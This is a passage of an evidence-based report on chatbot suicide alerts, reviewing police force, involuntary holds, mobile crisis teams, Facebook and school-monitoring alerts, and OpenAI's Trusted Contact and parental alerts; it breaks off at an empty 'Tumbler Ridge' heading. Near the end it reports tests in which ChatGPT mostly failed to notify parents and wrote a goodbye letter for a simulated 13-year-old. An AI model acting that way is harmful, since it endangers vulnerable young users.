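*Measuring disparities in police use of force and injury* (Laniyonu and Goff, 2021) compared the risk of police force and injury for people with and without serious mental illness. It used 28,649 use-of-force reports from nine city police departments for 2011 to 2017, in which officers had noted whether the person seemed mentally impaired. Because no agency counts how many city residents have a serious mental illness, the study estimated the number from a national survey and each neighborhood's age, income and other characteristics. People with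 serious mental illness made up between 1.3% and 3.1% of residents but 17% of those who experienced force and 20% of those who were injured. After adjustment for neighborhood, their risk of force was 11.6 times that of people without serious mental illness, and their risk of injury was 10.7 times as high.

These disparities are measured, but like the figure of 16, they are limited because they compare residents rather than encounters. *Responding to crisis* cites an estimate that about 10% of police encounters involve a person with serious mental illness. If that were true in these nine cities, the risk of force per encounter would be a little under twice as high for people with serious mental illness, and the rest of the disparity would come from their meeting police more often.

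The departments were also not a random sample. Officers judged people's mental health at a glance, and the survey behind the population estimates dates from 2001 to 2003. Officers miss mental illness more often than they see it where it doesn't exist, which would make the true disparity larger. But the survey may have missed many homeless people, who have high rates of serious mental illness, and that would make the true disparity smaller.

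### Race

In most of the cities with usable data, Black people experienced a larger share of force after mental health calls than their share of the population. MindSite News gives these examples:

| City | Period | Black share of population | Black share of force incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 2020–2024 | 27% | two-thirds |
| Minneapolis | 2008–2023 | 19% | more than a third |
| Stockton | 2015–2023 | 13% | almost a third |
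| Portland | 2017–2020 | 6% | almost a fifth |
| Buffalo | 2012–2023 | 32% | more than 40% |

Cincinnati was an exception, with all 37 of its recorded cases involving white people. The figures establish that police use force on Black and white residents at different rates, but not that officers treat them differently once they arrive. That would require comparing force with the number of crisis calls about each group. In Chicago, most mental health calls to 911 came from mainly Black neighborhoods, where residents have fewer other places to turn, so some of the gap there reflects how often police come.

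The data on shootings are less consistent. Black men are about 7% of the US population but about one in six of the 2,053 people with signs of mental illness in the Post's database. In Ward and colleagues' data, though, Black people made up 15% of those shot in cases involving mental health or substance use and 23% of those shot in other cases. The researchers suggest that Black Americans may have lower rates of psychiatric disorders at the ages when most shootings happen, or that reporters may be quicker to mention mental illness when the person shot is white. If the second explanation is right, the recorded number of Black people shot during a crisis is too low.

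On January 4, 2024, Kabira Yakini, a Black yoga instructor in Louisville, was upset about her runaway son and a year without work. She said on Facebook Live that she wished she and her children could leave this earth painlessly. A stranger watching took this for a suicide threat and called for help. Yakini told the officers at her door that she was fine and would go to a hospital with her sister, who was on the way. Her own video shows an officer pushing in and throwing her to the ground, where she hit her head. Police then took her to a hospital, which released her.

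Louisville has a program that sends clinicians instead of police, but Yakini later learned that her case hadn't qualified because a third party had called. An AI company would also be a third party, and it too would be working from words the person may not have meant literally. Yakini told MindSite News that the encounter left her with depression. Hers is a single account, so it can't show how often this happens.

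### What forced hospitalization does

A police visit can end in an involuntary hold, and American hospitals impose an estimated 1.2 million of these a year. It is hard to tell whether holds help, because doctors detain the patients who seem most likely to die. If more of those patients later kill themselves than patients who weren't detained, the hospital may have harmed them, or the doctors may have recognized who was in danger.

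Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025), in *A Danger to Self and Others*, found a way around this problem in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. A relative, neighbor, doctor or police officer there can ask for someone to be evaluated. Family and friends make about half of the requests, and police make 22.5%. If the request is approved, police bring the person to an emergency department, where a doctor, not necessarily a psychiatrist, decides whether they are a danger to themselves or others. The doctor can have them held for up to five days. A court can then add 20 more, and does so in roughly 40% of stays, according to the team's *FAQ about Involuntary Hospitalization*.

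Patients do not choose which doctor evaluates them, and some doctors hold people much more readily than others. Suppose two doctors each evaluate 1,000 patients, and one holds 800 while the other holds 600. If patients are assigned by chance, the two groups should be equally ill on average. Within three months, 13 of the first doctor's patients and 11 of the second doctor's have died. The first doctor held 200 more people and had two more deaths, so each 100 extra holds led to one extra death. These numbers are invented, but the study applies the same method, which economists call instrumental variables, to county records of deaths, criminal charges, earnings and shelter stays.

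The researchers found that an involuntary hold raised the chance of dying by suicide or overdose within three months by 1.0 percentage point, from a base of 1.1%. It raised the chance of a violent crime charge by 2.6 points, from a base of 3.3%. Hospitalization also reduced employment and earnings. More than half of the people evaluated had held a job in the year before. Hospitalization also led more people who had not used a homeless shelter in the previous year to use one. The researchers found no sign that patients died because their drug tolerance had fallen in the hospital. They also found no meaningful increase in outpatient care afterward, which might have offset the harm.

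The findings apply only to what the researchers call judgment calls, meaning patients whom some doctors would hold and others would release. They don't cover a patient who has just survived a serious attempt and promises to try again, because every doctor would hold that person, which leaves no similar released patients for comparison. They also don't compare hospitalization with no contact at all. The released patients had already been transported by police and evaluated, and almost all went home with a referral to voluntary care.

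The writer Freddie deBoer, in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, disputes the study's two main assumptions: that patients reach doctors at random, and that a doctor affects the outcome only through the decision to hold or release. The second objection is more serious. A doctor who holds people readily may also treat those they release differently, for instance by spending less time on a safety plan, and the estimated effect of the hold would then include harm the doctor caused in another way. DeBoer also complains that none of the three researchers has meaningful psychiatric training, but that is true of many economists who study medicine and doesn't show that the method failed. Psychiatry at the Margins' *Groundbreaking Analysis Upends Our Understanding of Psychiatric Holds* is much more favorable but stresses that the result applies only to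 cases on which doctors disagree.

The estimate comes from one preliminary study of one county, and it counts accidental overdoses among the deaths. Results might differ in countries with better aftercare, or where people rarely lose their jobs over a week in the hospital. But if the estimate is even roughly right, these holds are much deadlier than the police visits that lead to them. There is one extra death per 100 judgment-call holds, while police kill very roughly one person per 100,000 visits. Even if only one visit in 100 ended in such a hold, the holds would cause about ten times as many deaths as the police did.

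Hospitals surely save some people. Someone who has taken an overdose may need emergency care to survive, whether or not a psychiatric hold follows. Emanuel and colleagues cite research that most people who die by suicide decide to act only shortly beforehand, so keeping someone away from the means for a few days might give the impulse time to pass. They also cite studies in which lithium, antipsychotics and antidepressants substantially reduced deaths among people with serious mental illness, and that treatment can start in a hospital. These are good reasons to expect a benefit for patients in the greatest danger, but none of this evidence measures the effect of an involuntary hold on them.

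The more direct evidence is discouraging but weaker than the Allegheny study's. Goldman-Mellor and colleagues followed people who came to California emergency departments after harming themselves. After adjusting for observed differences between patients, they found "no clear evidence that hospitalization reduces suicide risk". Such adjustments can't account for everything a doctor notices about a patient, so the admission of the sickest patients could still hide a real benefit. Suicide risk is also high just after discharge, which could mean that the stay did harm, that it ended too soon, or that these patients were in great danger all along.

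If the users a chatbot flagged reached a hospital, doctors would probably have to make a judgment call about whether to hold many of them. Someone who wrote about a suicide plan at two in the morning might tell a doctor at five that the feeling had passed, and doctors would differ on whether to believe them.

### Whether fear makes people hide suicidal thoughts

The deterrence argument is that people who expect police or a locked ward will stop telling anyone they are suicidal. *Most US Adults Remain Unaware of 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2023) reports an April 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults. Asked what would worry them about contacting the lifeline, 41% chose police being sent, 40% chose being forced to go to the hospital, and 23% chose ending up in jail. Among LGBT+ adults, 55% worried about police, compared with 40% of straight adults.

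Only 18% of the people polled had heard of 988, so most were reacting to a service new to them. A separate poll, YouGov's *988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline*, found that smaller shares worried about police (33%) and forced hospitalization (29%). Yet in the same survey, 35% said that 988 should send police if someone is at imminent risk, and 24% said that the person should be forced to go to a hospital.

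These polls measured worry about police, but someone who worries may still call. YouGov's *Few Americans know about 988 suicide lifeline* reports what people expected to do, which is slightly closer to behavior, though someone who expects to call may not. Only 28% of people who rated their mental health as fair or worse, the group most likely to need the line, expected to contact 988 in an emergency, a smaller share than among people in better mental health. The survey did not ask what they would do instead, and some may have known of other help.

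Involuntary dispatch is rare except for callers at imminent risk, but they are also the people whose silence would be most dangerous.

There is little evidence about people who have been through a police visit or an involuntary hold. Emanuel and colleagues cite a study by Jordan and McNiel in which patients who felt coerced into the hospital were more likely to attempt suicide later. The patients who felt most coerced may have been more ill to begin with, and the study doesn't show that they had stopped confiding in anyone.

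Amy Watson, a professor of social work at Wayne State University, told MindSite News that people who want to avoid police put off seeking help until the situation is dire. In 2017 Dainius Pūras, the United Nations' expert on the right to health, wrote that involuntary treatment had made many people "fearful of seeking help" from mainstream services. Neither said how large this effect is. A proper test would follow people who had experienced a police visit or a hold, along with similar people who had been in similar danger but had experienced neither. It would ask both groups in confidence whether they had since hidden suicidal thoughts from someone who could have helped.

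The effect could be larger for chatbots than for crisis lines, because some users, like Sophie Rottenberg, tell a chatbot what they tell nobody else. If those users learned that a conversation could bring police, some might stop mentioning suicide, and the chatbot would then have no reason even to suggest a helpline. Nobody has shown how many would. An AI company could start to find out by tracking how often users disclose suicidal thoughts before and after it announces a new kind of alert. Trying the alert in some places before others would help separate its effect from other changes.

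## What mobile crisis teams achieve and where they are missing

One way to avoid the harms of a police visit is to send someone other than police. Researchers have tracked more than 100 such programs in the US, and over half of the largest US cities have one, according to The Marshall Project (2024). The best evaluations found that these programs reduce arrests, involuntary holds or both. But there are few teams, many don't work at night, and their rules often exclude the people closest to killing themselves.

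### How a team reaches someone

A mobile crisis team may get a case from a crisis line, a 911 dispatcher, or police officers at the scene who decide a health worker would do better. Some researchers use "mobile crisis team" only for clinicians who go to mental health emergencies, and call units that answer a wider range of 911 calls "community responders".

In New York, a call has to pass two screenings before the city's program, B-HEARD, sends a team. A police call-taker asks whether the person is suicidal, violent, armed or affected by drugs or alcohol. An ambulance call-taker then asks a computerized set of questions and gives the call a code. B-HEARD teams now go only to calls with one particular code. Police officers and an ambulance go to the rest, including any call that no ambulance call-taker picks up, according to the NYC Comptroller's *Audit of the Behavioral Health Emergency Assistance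 Response Division's Effectiveness*.

The HEART program in Durham, North Carolina, relies more on software, which picks one of over 1,000 codes based on the caller's answers. A clinician in the 911 center settles suitable calls by phone and sends someone only if talking isn't enough. *What is the Best Response?* (Ba, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this system and evaluates its results.

Most teams have two or three members:

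| Program | Who travels | Hours | Calls the team does not take alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAHOOTS, Eugene, Oregon (until 2025) | Medic and crisis worker | All hours | Crimes and potentially dangerous situations |
| STAR, Denver (2020 pilot) | Mental health clinician and paramedic | Weekdays, 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. | Weapons, threats, violence, serious medical needs |
| B-HEARD, New York | Social worker and two emergency medical technicians | Daily, 9 a.m. to 1 a.m. | Anyone currently suicidal, violent or armed |
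| HEART, Durham | Clinician, peer supporter and emergency medical technician | Daily, 15 hours | Suicide attempts, domestic violence, weapons |

Mobile crisis teams can be much slower than police. In Eugene, a CAHOOTS team going alone arrived an average of 64 minutes after the call, compared with 24 minutes for police going alone, according to records for 2014 to 2021 analyzed in *Mobile Crisis Response Teams Support Better Policing* (Davis, Norris and colleagues, 2026). The teams' calls were less urgent, and there were few vans. San Francisco's street crisis team averaged about 16 minutes over 12,581 calls, according to the Policing Project's *Report on Alternative First Response in San Francisco*. *From Dispatch to Doorstep* (Stuart and Dolan, 2026), a report for New York's Independent Budget Office, gives median response times for early 2025 of 21 minutes for B-HEARD and 52 minutes for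 Philadelphia's teams.

Once there, the team checks for injuries, asks about suicide and tries to calm things down. It may phone the person's own doctor, arrange counseling, or drive them to a clinic or a friend's house. CAHOOTS workers had no power to arrest anyone. Some other teams can start the process for an involuntary hold, so a visit without police can still end in a forced hospital stay. *Examining Alternative Response* (Yamamoto, Obiora and Solis Torres, 2025) describes responders calling a licensed supervisor to the scene for a second opinion before deciding on a hold.

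Teams call police if they find violence or a threat they can't manage, but this seems to be uncommon. In at most 3.5% of team responses in Eugene, dispatchers sent police after the team had arrived. In Durham, requests for backup rose about 4 percentage points from a base of 3% when HEART began, then declined as the program matured.

### What the evaluations found

NRI's *Behavioral Health Crisis System Outcomes and Information Technology, 2025* (2025), which draws on data from state mental health agencies, reports encouraging results from one state. The state's crisis center resolved 78% of contacts without further intervention. Another 21% needed a mobile crisis team, and the teams resolved 72% of those crises without more intensive care. Only 3.5% of all contacts ended in an emergency room, hospital or similar setting.

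Most states send teams far less often. Among the 35 states that reported a figure, the median share of contacts that led to a team being sent was 3.4%, and the highest was 21%. Teams resolved a median of 67% of visits, close to the example state's share, but the figure ranged from 26% to 95% across states, so states probably don't all define "resolved" the same way. The term also covers only the visit, so a visit would still count as resolved if the person agreed to stay home and died a week later. Only eight states measured whether their crisis services reduced suicide attempts or deaths.

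Stronger evidence comes from studies that estimate what would have happened without a team. *A community response approach to mental health and substance abuse crises* (Dee and Pyne, 2022) studied STAR, which sent its van to eight of Denver's 36 police precincts for six months in 2020. It compared the change in recorded offenses in those precincts with the change in the other 28. Minor offenses such as trespassing and disorderly conduct fell by 34% relative to the other precincts, with no detectable change in serious crime.

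Some of that drop occurred because health workers don't file crime reports. Before the pilot, incidents like those STAR handled produced an average of 1.4 recorded offenses each, so the team's 748 calls would have lowered the count by about 1,047 even if nobody behaved differently. The estimated drop was 1,376, and Dee and Pyne take the difference as a sign that real crime fell too. But the margin of error around the 34% estimate runs from roughly 24% to 42%, or about 950 to 1,700 offenses. That range includes 1,047, so missing reports could explain the whole drop. Better evidence that real crime fell is that minor offenses also declined when the van was off duty.

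The CAHOOTS study is more relevant to suicidal users because it counted involuntary holds. Between 2014 and 2018, the service expanded five times, adding new hours and coverage of neighboring Springfield. Davis and colleagues compared how 911 calls changed after each expansion with how they changed in the other city over the same months. The expansions raised the share of calls that got a team by 7.5 percentage points and lowered the share that ended in arrest by about 1.8 points. If the teams caused the whole decline, each team response cut the chance of arrest by about 24 percentage points (1.8 ÷ 7.5), from a base of 32%.

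"Arrest" in these records includes detention for mental illness or intoxication. Involuntary holds account for 15 of the 24 points and detention to sober up for another 5. Fewer holds may have spared people the harm that the Allegheny County study found, but the study's estimate of extra deaths can't be applied directly to Oregon, because a police hold there comes earlier in the process than the Pennsylvania doctors' decisions.

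CAHOOTS usually worked with police rather than replacing them. The team went alone on about 40% of the responses that the expansions created. On most of the rest, police arrived first, checked for danger and then left the team to handle the call. Most of the reduction in arrests came from these shared calls.

In Durham, Ba and colleagues compared calls that qualified for HEART with calls that always went to police, such as reports of suspicious activity, before and after the program began in June 2022. On calls that HEART handled, crime reports fell by 9.2 percentage points, a drop of more than half, and arrests fell by 2.8 points from a base of 5%. The effects were smaller for mental health crises than for complaints such as trespassing. Addresses that HEART had served were no more likely than before to have another 911 call within 31 days.

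Nearly all of the improvement came from phone clinicians and unarmed teams. HEART's co-responder teams, which include a police officer, had little effect on arrests or crime reports. *San Mateo County, California Community Wellness and Crisis Response Team* (Dee, Geiser and colleagues, 2024) also found no detectable effect of co-responders on arrests or use of force. But involuntary holds fell by about 16%, or 334 holds over two years, in the four cities with co-responders relative to places without them. CalMatters (2025) reported that by December 2025 the researchers' estimate was 17%, or about 370 holds, and nearly every city in the county had adopted the model.

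In San Mateo County, the officer makes the scene safe, the clinician assesses the person, and the two agree on what to do, according to the John W. Gardner Center's *San Mateo County, California Community Wellness and Crisis Response Team* (2024). A clinician's visit lowered the chance of an involuntary psychiatric hold by about 12 percentage points. Over 1,577 visits, that is roughly 190 fewer holds, compared with the 334 estimated from the comparison with other cities. The gap may exist because clinicians' follow-up calls prevented some later crises, or because the comparison cities differed in ways the study missed. The evaluation also found 17% fewer calls coded as mental health incidents, but no change once welfare checks and disturbances were included, so dispatchers may just have been coding calls differently.

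None of these evaluations tracked later suicide attempts. Davis and colleagues looked at use of force and at people found dead on arrival, but both were too rare to support a conclusion. KFF cites a study in which suicide deaths among people aged 15 to 34 were about 11% lower than expected in the years after 988 launched, but that estimate doesn't isolate the effect of mobile teams from that of phone counseling or other changes.

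Patients seem to like the teams. In a New York City survey, 96% of respondents said B-HEARD had helped them. But the city surveyed only patients who had accepted its services, and only a fifth of them replied.

### Whether teams get only the easier calls

CAHOOTS used to report that its teams needed police backup on only about 1% of calls. Dispatchers had already kept the dangerous calls away from teams working alone, so the low rate doesn't prove that police are unnecessary. Police may see more violence because they get the calls where violence is likely.

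This objection is right about simple comparisons, though their bias doesn't always favor the teams. In the raw Eugene records, involuntary holds are more common when a team is sent, because dispatchers send teams to people in mental distress. The comparison around the expansions instead suggests that sending a team makes a hold less likely. The calls in question were also difficult in one sense, because 32% of them would have ended in arrest or detention without a team, more than three times the rate for other calls.

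RTI's *Evaluating Alternative Strategies to Traditional Local Police Response* takes another way around the problem by comparing eligible Durham calls that got an unarmed team with similar eligible calls that went to police because no team was free. Arrests, citations and offense reports were all less common when a team responded. Busy nights may differ from quiet ones in other ways, but at least both groups of calls had passed the same screening.

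Davis and colleagues refined this idea by comparing calls from the same city, month, weekday and hour that came in when different numbers of teams happened to be busy. In this comparison, the effect on arrests shrank to 4.5 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. About half of the extra visits made when more teams were free went to people who would otherwise have had no response. A city that already has a good service may therefore avoid fewer arrests by adding another van than it did by adding its first.

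No such method can yet show whether teams prevent deaths during the visit. Police kill very roughly one person per 100,000 crisis visits. B-HEARD answered 24,071 calls over three fiscal years. Even if nobody had died, that record would be statistically compatible with a risk as high as one in 8,000. American teams saw 890,753 people in 2024, so a national register of deaths and serious injuries could give a better estimate, but it would still have to allow for the screening. In countries where police rarely shoot anyone, teams have fewer such deaths to prevent, and their main benefit might be fewer forced hospital stays.

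### Where there is no team to send

Eugene's service, which began in 1989, was the oldest of its kind in the country, and many cities copied it. It stopped on April 7, 2025, which White Bird Clinic's *Mobile Crisis Responses Changes in Eugene Beginning April 7* (2025) attributes to a lack of money. The clinic had planned to cut round-the-clock cover to two shifts a week, but the city and the clinic ended their contract instead, according to OPB's *Eugene after CAHOOTS* (2025).

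The surrounding county has a newer mobile crisis service, which arrives in 20 minutes on average. In April 2026 the city announced a smaller program of peer workers, described in OPB's *Eugene announces new peer navigation program following loss of CAHOOTS* (2026). The organizers had not yet set its hours but were considering late morning to early evening. A local campaigner complained that the program is tied to particular locations and offers no basic medical care.

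New York still has its program, B-HEARD, but most callers don't get a team. The program covers 31 of the city's 78 police precincts. Over three fiscal years, the Comptroller's auditors counted 96,291 mental health calls within its area and hours. The city classed 37,113 of them as eligible, and 13,042 of those (35%) got no team. Officials said that teams were mostly busy elsewhere, but the city kept no record of the reasons. Another 14,200 eligible calls came in overnight, outside the program's hours.

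More recent figures conflict. Stuart and Dolan found that the city assigned a team to 37% of eligible calls in early 2025, while the NYC Mayor's Office of Community Mental Health's *B-HEARD Data Tables* (2025) put the share that teams answered at 63%. The figures differ because the two offices started from different totals and counted different shares as eligible. By either count, teams answered about 15% of all mental health calls in the area.

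Other programs have similar gaps. HEART does not run overnight and misses some eligible calls during the day, according to its director in ABC11's *Durham's HEART program shows major drop in crime reports since inception*. San Mateo's clinicians worked mostly on weekdays from nine to six. Dispatchers and officers there flagged 4,538 calls as suitable, and the clinicians reached 1,577. Four of the nine programs that Yamamoto and colleagues examined ran around the clock. More than half of 624 eligible calls in Orange County, North Carolina, got no team, according to the UNC School of Government's *New Report Evaluating Orange County's Crisis Assistance, Response, & Engagement (CARE) Team*.

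Distance adds to the delay outside cities. An available team 40 miles away needs about 40 minutes on a fast road, and a county with one team has nobody to send while that team is on another call. A state can report statewide coverage and still have waits this long.

Funding for mobile crisis teams is likely to get tighter. KFF reports that states' mobile crisis volume was 40% higher in 2024 than in 2022, partly because of a temporary increase in federal funding through Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes. The extra funding ends in 2027, as wider federal Medicaid cuts strain state budgets, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *In-State Call Answer Rates for 988 Lifeline*.

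Teams are expensive to keep on call. B-HEARD's budget is about $35 million a year, or around $3,400 per response. Ba and colleagues estimate that HEART responses, including those by phone, cost $1,191 on average and save $2,093, mostly through fewer arrests and less crime. But that saving includes intangible costs of crime, such as victims' suffering, and this part of it can't fund the teams. Davis and colleagues likewise concluded that expanding CAHOOTS had saved public money, but the clinic that ran it still couldn't afford to continue.

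### Which calls a team can take from police

A mobile crisis team can respond instead of police when someone is thinking about suicide but has not begun an attempt, has no weapon, can wait for help and will open the door to a stranger. HEART's list of suitable calls includes suicide threats. Teams can also handle many welfare checks if the person answers the door. If nobody answers and the person may be unconscious inside, the team will need police or firefighters to get in.

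An overdose needs an ambulance. The medic on a CAHOOTS van was usually an emergency medical technician, who could give oxygen or a drug that reverses an opioid overdose but could not give intravenous fluids.

Calls involving guns are the largest gap in coverage, because guns figure in more than half of American suicides. B-HEARD requires the caller to confirm that no known weapon is on site, so police may be sent even if the only weapon is a pistol in a drawer. Co-responder teams can go to such calls, but they include an armed officer. B-HEARD's rule protects unarmed workers, though it may also exclude people they could have helped. In 2016 an emergency medical technician in New York persuaded Deborah Danner, a 66-year-old woman in a mental health crisis, to put down a pair of scissors and a baseball bat. Police then arrived, Danner picked up the scissors and bat again, and an officer shot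 and killed her.

Teams also need consent for most of what they do. When someone refuses to go to a hospital and a clinician believes they will die otherwise, police usually force them to go. If police won't, there may be nobody else to do it. CalMatters (2025) described a California mother who hired a bounty hunter to get her son to an urgent evaluation.

Suppose that at two in the morning the user has an unopened bottle of pills and agrees to a visit. In a city with an all-night mobile crisis service that accepts suicidal callers, a team could go. In New York, B-HEARD would have stopped work at 1 a.m., and even at noon dispatchers would send police if they coded the person as currently suicidal.

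## What AI companies do now, and what earlier automatic alerts led to

Years before ChatGPT existed, software was prompting calls to emergency responders about people who might be in danger, first at Facebook and then on the accounts and laptops that American schools give to children. Some of those alerts brought help in time, but others sent police to families who had no emergency. OpenAI now alerts some users' friends and parents, but it refers adults to the police only for threats to other people.

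### Facebook's suicide alerts

In early 2017 Facebook began testing software in the US that looked for posts by people at risk of suicide, and it extended the program to most of the world that November. The software scored each post and its replies, because a reply such as "Are you ok?" may mean that a friend has noticed something wrong. Trained reviewers then read the most worrying posts. They could show the user a helpline or, if the danger seemed immediate, ask local emergency services to visit. Facebook left out the European Union, which has stricter data-protection law.

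Facebook reported more than 100 welfare checks in one month of 2017. In 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that it had helped emergency services reach about 3,500 people in the past year, or almost ten a day. It is unclear how many of those cases began with the software and how many with a friend reporting a post.

Neither number shows how many of these people were in danger or what happened to them after the visit. Ian Barnett and the psychiatrist John Torous criticized the program's lack of transparency in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2019. A hospital that wanted to screen millions of people for suicide risk would have to show that the screening did more good than harm, and Facebook had published no such evidence. Torous had called the program "black box medicine" in a December 2018 *New York Times* article by Natasha Singer.

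Singer also described a police visit to a woman in Ohio that followed a call from Facebook. She told the officer that she was not thinking of killing herself, but he said she had to go to a hospital, willingly or not. An officer at the door has no good way to tell whether the alert was wrong or the woman was hiding how she felt.

### Police visits prompted by school software

Gaggle and GoGuardian sell American schools software that monitors what students write or search for on school accounts and devices. Alerts normally go to school staff, but if an alert arrives at night, the staff may pass it to police, who then go to the child's home.

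Ellen Barry described two such visits in the *New York Times* in December 2024. In Neosho, Missouri, a 16-year-old girl used her school laptop to tell a friend that she planned to overdose. The software alerted the school's head counselor, who called the police, and an officer woke the girl's mother before dawn. The girl had already taken about 15 pills, and they rushed her to a hospital. In the other case, police woke a family because of a poem their daughter had written years earlier. The first visit may have saved the girl's life because an officer arrived within hours at a home where nobody else knew of the danger.

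The Associated Press reported in August 2025 that the monitoring company Gaggle had flagged nearly 1,200 incidents in ten months in the Lawrence, Kansas, school district. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 false alarms over homework. Gaggle's human reviewers screen flagged material before the company alerts a school, so a brief review by a stranger evidently still lets many false alarms through. The alerts covered drugs, violence and nudity as well as suicide, so the share of suicide alerts that were correct could be higher or lower than the overall share.

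In Polk County, Florida, officers said nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years had led to 72 involuntary holds, about one for every seven alerts. Some of those children may have been close to killing themselves. But if Florida doctors face the same kind of judgment calls as the doctors in Allegheny County, others probably went to a locked ward when a talk with a parent would have been enough. The two totals can't show how many children were in each group.

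Schools know who a child is, where the child lives and which adult to phone, which gives them one advantage over chatbot companies. OpenAI has tried to get similar information by asking users to name in advance an adult to contact.

### What happens when ChatGPT flags a suicidal adult

Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a period when OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation but did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm. OpenAI now searches for these signs, and since May 2026 adults have been able to ask it to alert someone if it finds them.

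The user first names one other adult in ChatGPT's settings. That person has a week to accept the invitation, and the feature stays off if they don't. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes what happens after that:

1. Monitoring software flags a conversation that may indicate a serious safety concern.
2. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch with that person first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
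3. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the situation, ideally within an hour.
4. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short message by email, text or app.

According to OpenAI's help page for the feature, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, no reviewer will get the conversation and the contact will hear nothing unless the user has first received the warning in the second step. This guarantee does not settle whether naming a contact months earlier is valid consent to a message sent during a crisis.

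The feature's trigger may have narrowed since launch. OpenAI first said it responded to talk of self-harm, but the help page refers to suicide, so it might exclude people who injure themselves without wanting to die. The feature also works only on personal accounts, so a student who confides in ChatGPT through a university account can't use it.

Suppose the user at two in the morning has named his sister as his contact. ChatGPT gives its warning almost at once, and a reviewer decides by three. His sister then gets a text saying that he discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern and asking her to reach out. If she is asleep, she may not see it until seven. OpenAI says the feature "is not an emergency service", and its process ends once the message is sent. A 988 center, by contrast, must confirm that responders reached the person.

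If the sister wakes up, she may well call the police herself. In its sample message, OpenAI advises contacts who are worried about immediate safety to call emergency services or a crisis line. If she lives in another city and her brother doesn't answer her calls, she has few other options. She would also know less than the reviewer did, because the message leaves out the conversation to protect the user's privacy. She could not tell a 911 dispatcher whether her brother had a gun or pills, or when he meant to act. With Trusted Contact, OpenAI doesn't have to call the police, but they may still come, and they may know very little about the situation.

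### What happens when the user is a teenager

Alerts about a teenager go to a parent whose account is linked to the teenager's. Either of them can send the invitation to link accounts, and OpenAI notifies the parent if the teenager later unlinks them. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes a similar process of software flagging followed by human review, after which parents get an email, a text and a phone alert unless they have opted out. OpenAI accepts that some alerts will be false and argues that alerting a parent is better than staying silent.

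That argument is reasonable when the parent will ask the teenager what is wrong. It is weaker when the parent is violent, or would punish the teenager for a secret they have been writing about. OpenAI shares only the information needed for the teenager's safety, but even an alert without details starts a conversation that some teenagers have reason to fear.

Speed is another weakness of OpenAI's parental alerts. MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* reported at the launch that parents could expect alerts hours after the conversation. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how long alerts take, how often the system misses one or how many families have linked their accounts. OpenAI has widened the alerts to cover disordered eating. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits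 on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July 2026 the company has also told linked parents when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence.

ChatGPT has done badly in outside tests of how it protects children. Researchers at a nonprofit posed as children and found that it failed to notify parents in almost all cases, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). In one conversation, it wrote a goodbye letter for a simulated 13-year-old. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media, which advises families on technology, tested the teenage version of ChatGPT that OpenAI announced in August 2026 and rated it an "unacceptable risk". The article quotes Robbie Torney, who leads the group's AI programs, as saying that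 the new version did not act very differently from the old one, even on telling parents that a child was in trouble.

A missing alert could mean that the software overlooked the danger, or that a reviewer read a staged conversation and doubted it. Only OpenAI can tell which happened, and a parent relying on the alerts gets no warning in either case. The company could fix the first problem by adjusting the software, but the second only by changing how its staff judge cases.

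OpenAI has promised to intervene more for teenagers than for adults. In September 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the parents and, if it couldn't reach them, would contact the authorities in a case of imminent harm. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) presents this as a choice to put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still working out when and how it would contact police or other emergency services. Its April 2026 description of its safety procedures covers alerts to parents but not what happens if nobody answers.

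The promise is hardest to apply to teenagers who have not linked an account. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* points out that their parents get no notifications. OpenAI may not know who the parents are, so under Altman's rule it would go straight to the authorities if a teenager were in imminent danger. The rule also depends on software that guesses a user's age from behavior. When in doubt, OpenAI treats the user as a teenager, so some adults could be subject to a policy on contacting police that was meant for children until they prove their age.

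### Whether OpenAI still keeps suicide cases from the police

In August 2025 OpenAI said it was "currently" not referring self-harm cases to police. That still appears to be its position for adults. Its April 2026 policy reserves police referrals for an imminent and credible risk to others, and Trusted Contact, launched nine days later, messages a friend and does not dispatch emergency responders. But neither the policy nor the launch announcement repeats the 2025 statement, and the privacy terms for Trusted Contact allow OpenAI to share related information with authorities where necessary to protect safety. This appears to leave OpenAI room to report a suicidal adult in an extreme case.

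| User | Danger | Whom OpenAI may alert |
|---|---|---|
| Adult without a trusted contact | Suicide | Nobody outside the company |
| Adult with a trusted contact | Suicide | The contact |
| Teenager with a linked parent account | Suicide or self-harm | The parent, or the authorities if harm is imminent and the parent is unreachable |
| Teenager without a linked account | Suicide or self-harm | Possibly the authorities, if harm is imminent |
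| Anyone | Violence toward others | Police, if the risk is imminent and credible |

A police visit to a suicidal user endangers the person it is supposed to protect. A threatened ex-wife or classmate faces no such trade-off and usually doesn't know the conversation took place. This is a better reason for treating the two cases differently than privacy, the reason OpenAI gave. Privacy can't explain the difference by itself, because conversations about hurting someone else are just as private.

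The process for violence is also longer than the one for suicide. After the first review, most cases that break the rules end with a ban. A few go to a deeper investigation, where staff assess the risk against structured criteria and mental health experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI says its criteria for police referral are flexible because a user may be dangerous without naming a target, a weapon and a time. The company has faced intense criticism for its decision not to call the police in one case.

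### Tumbler Ridge

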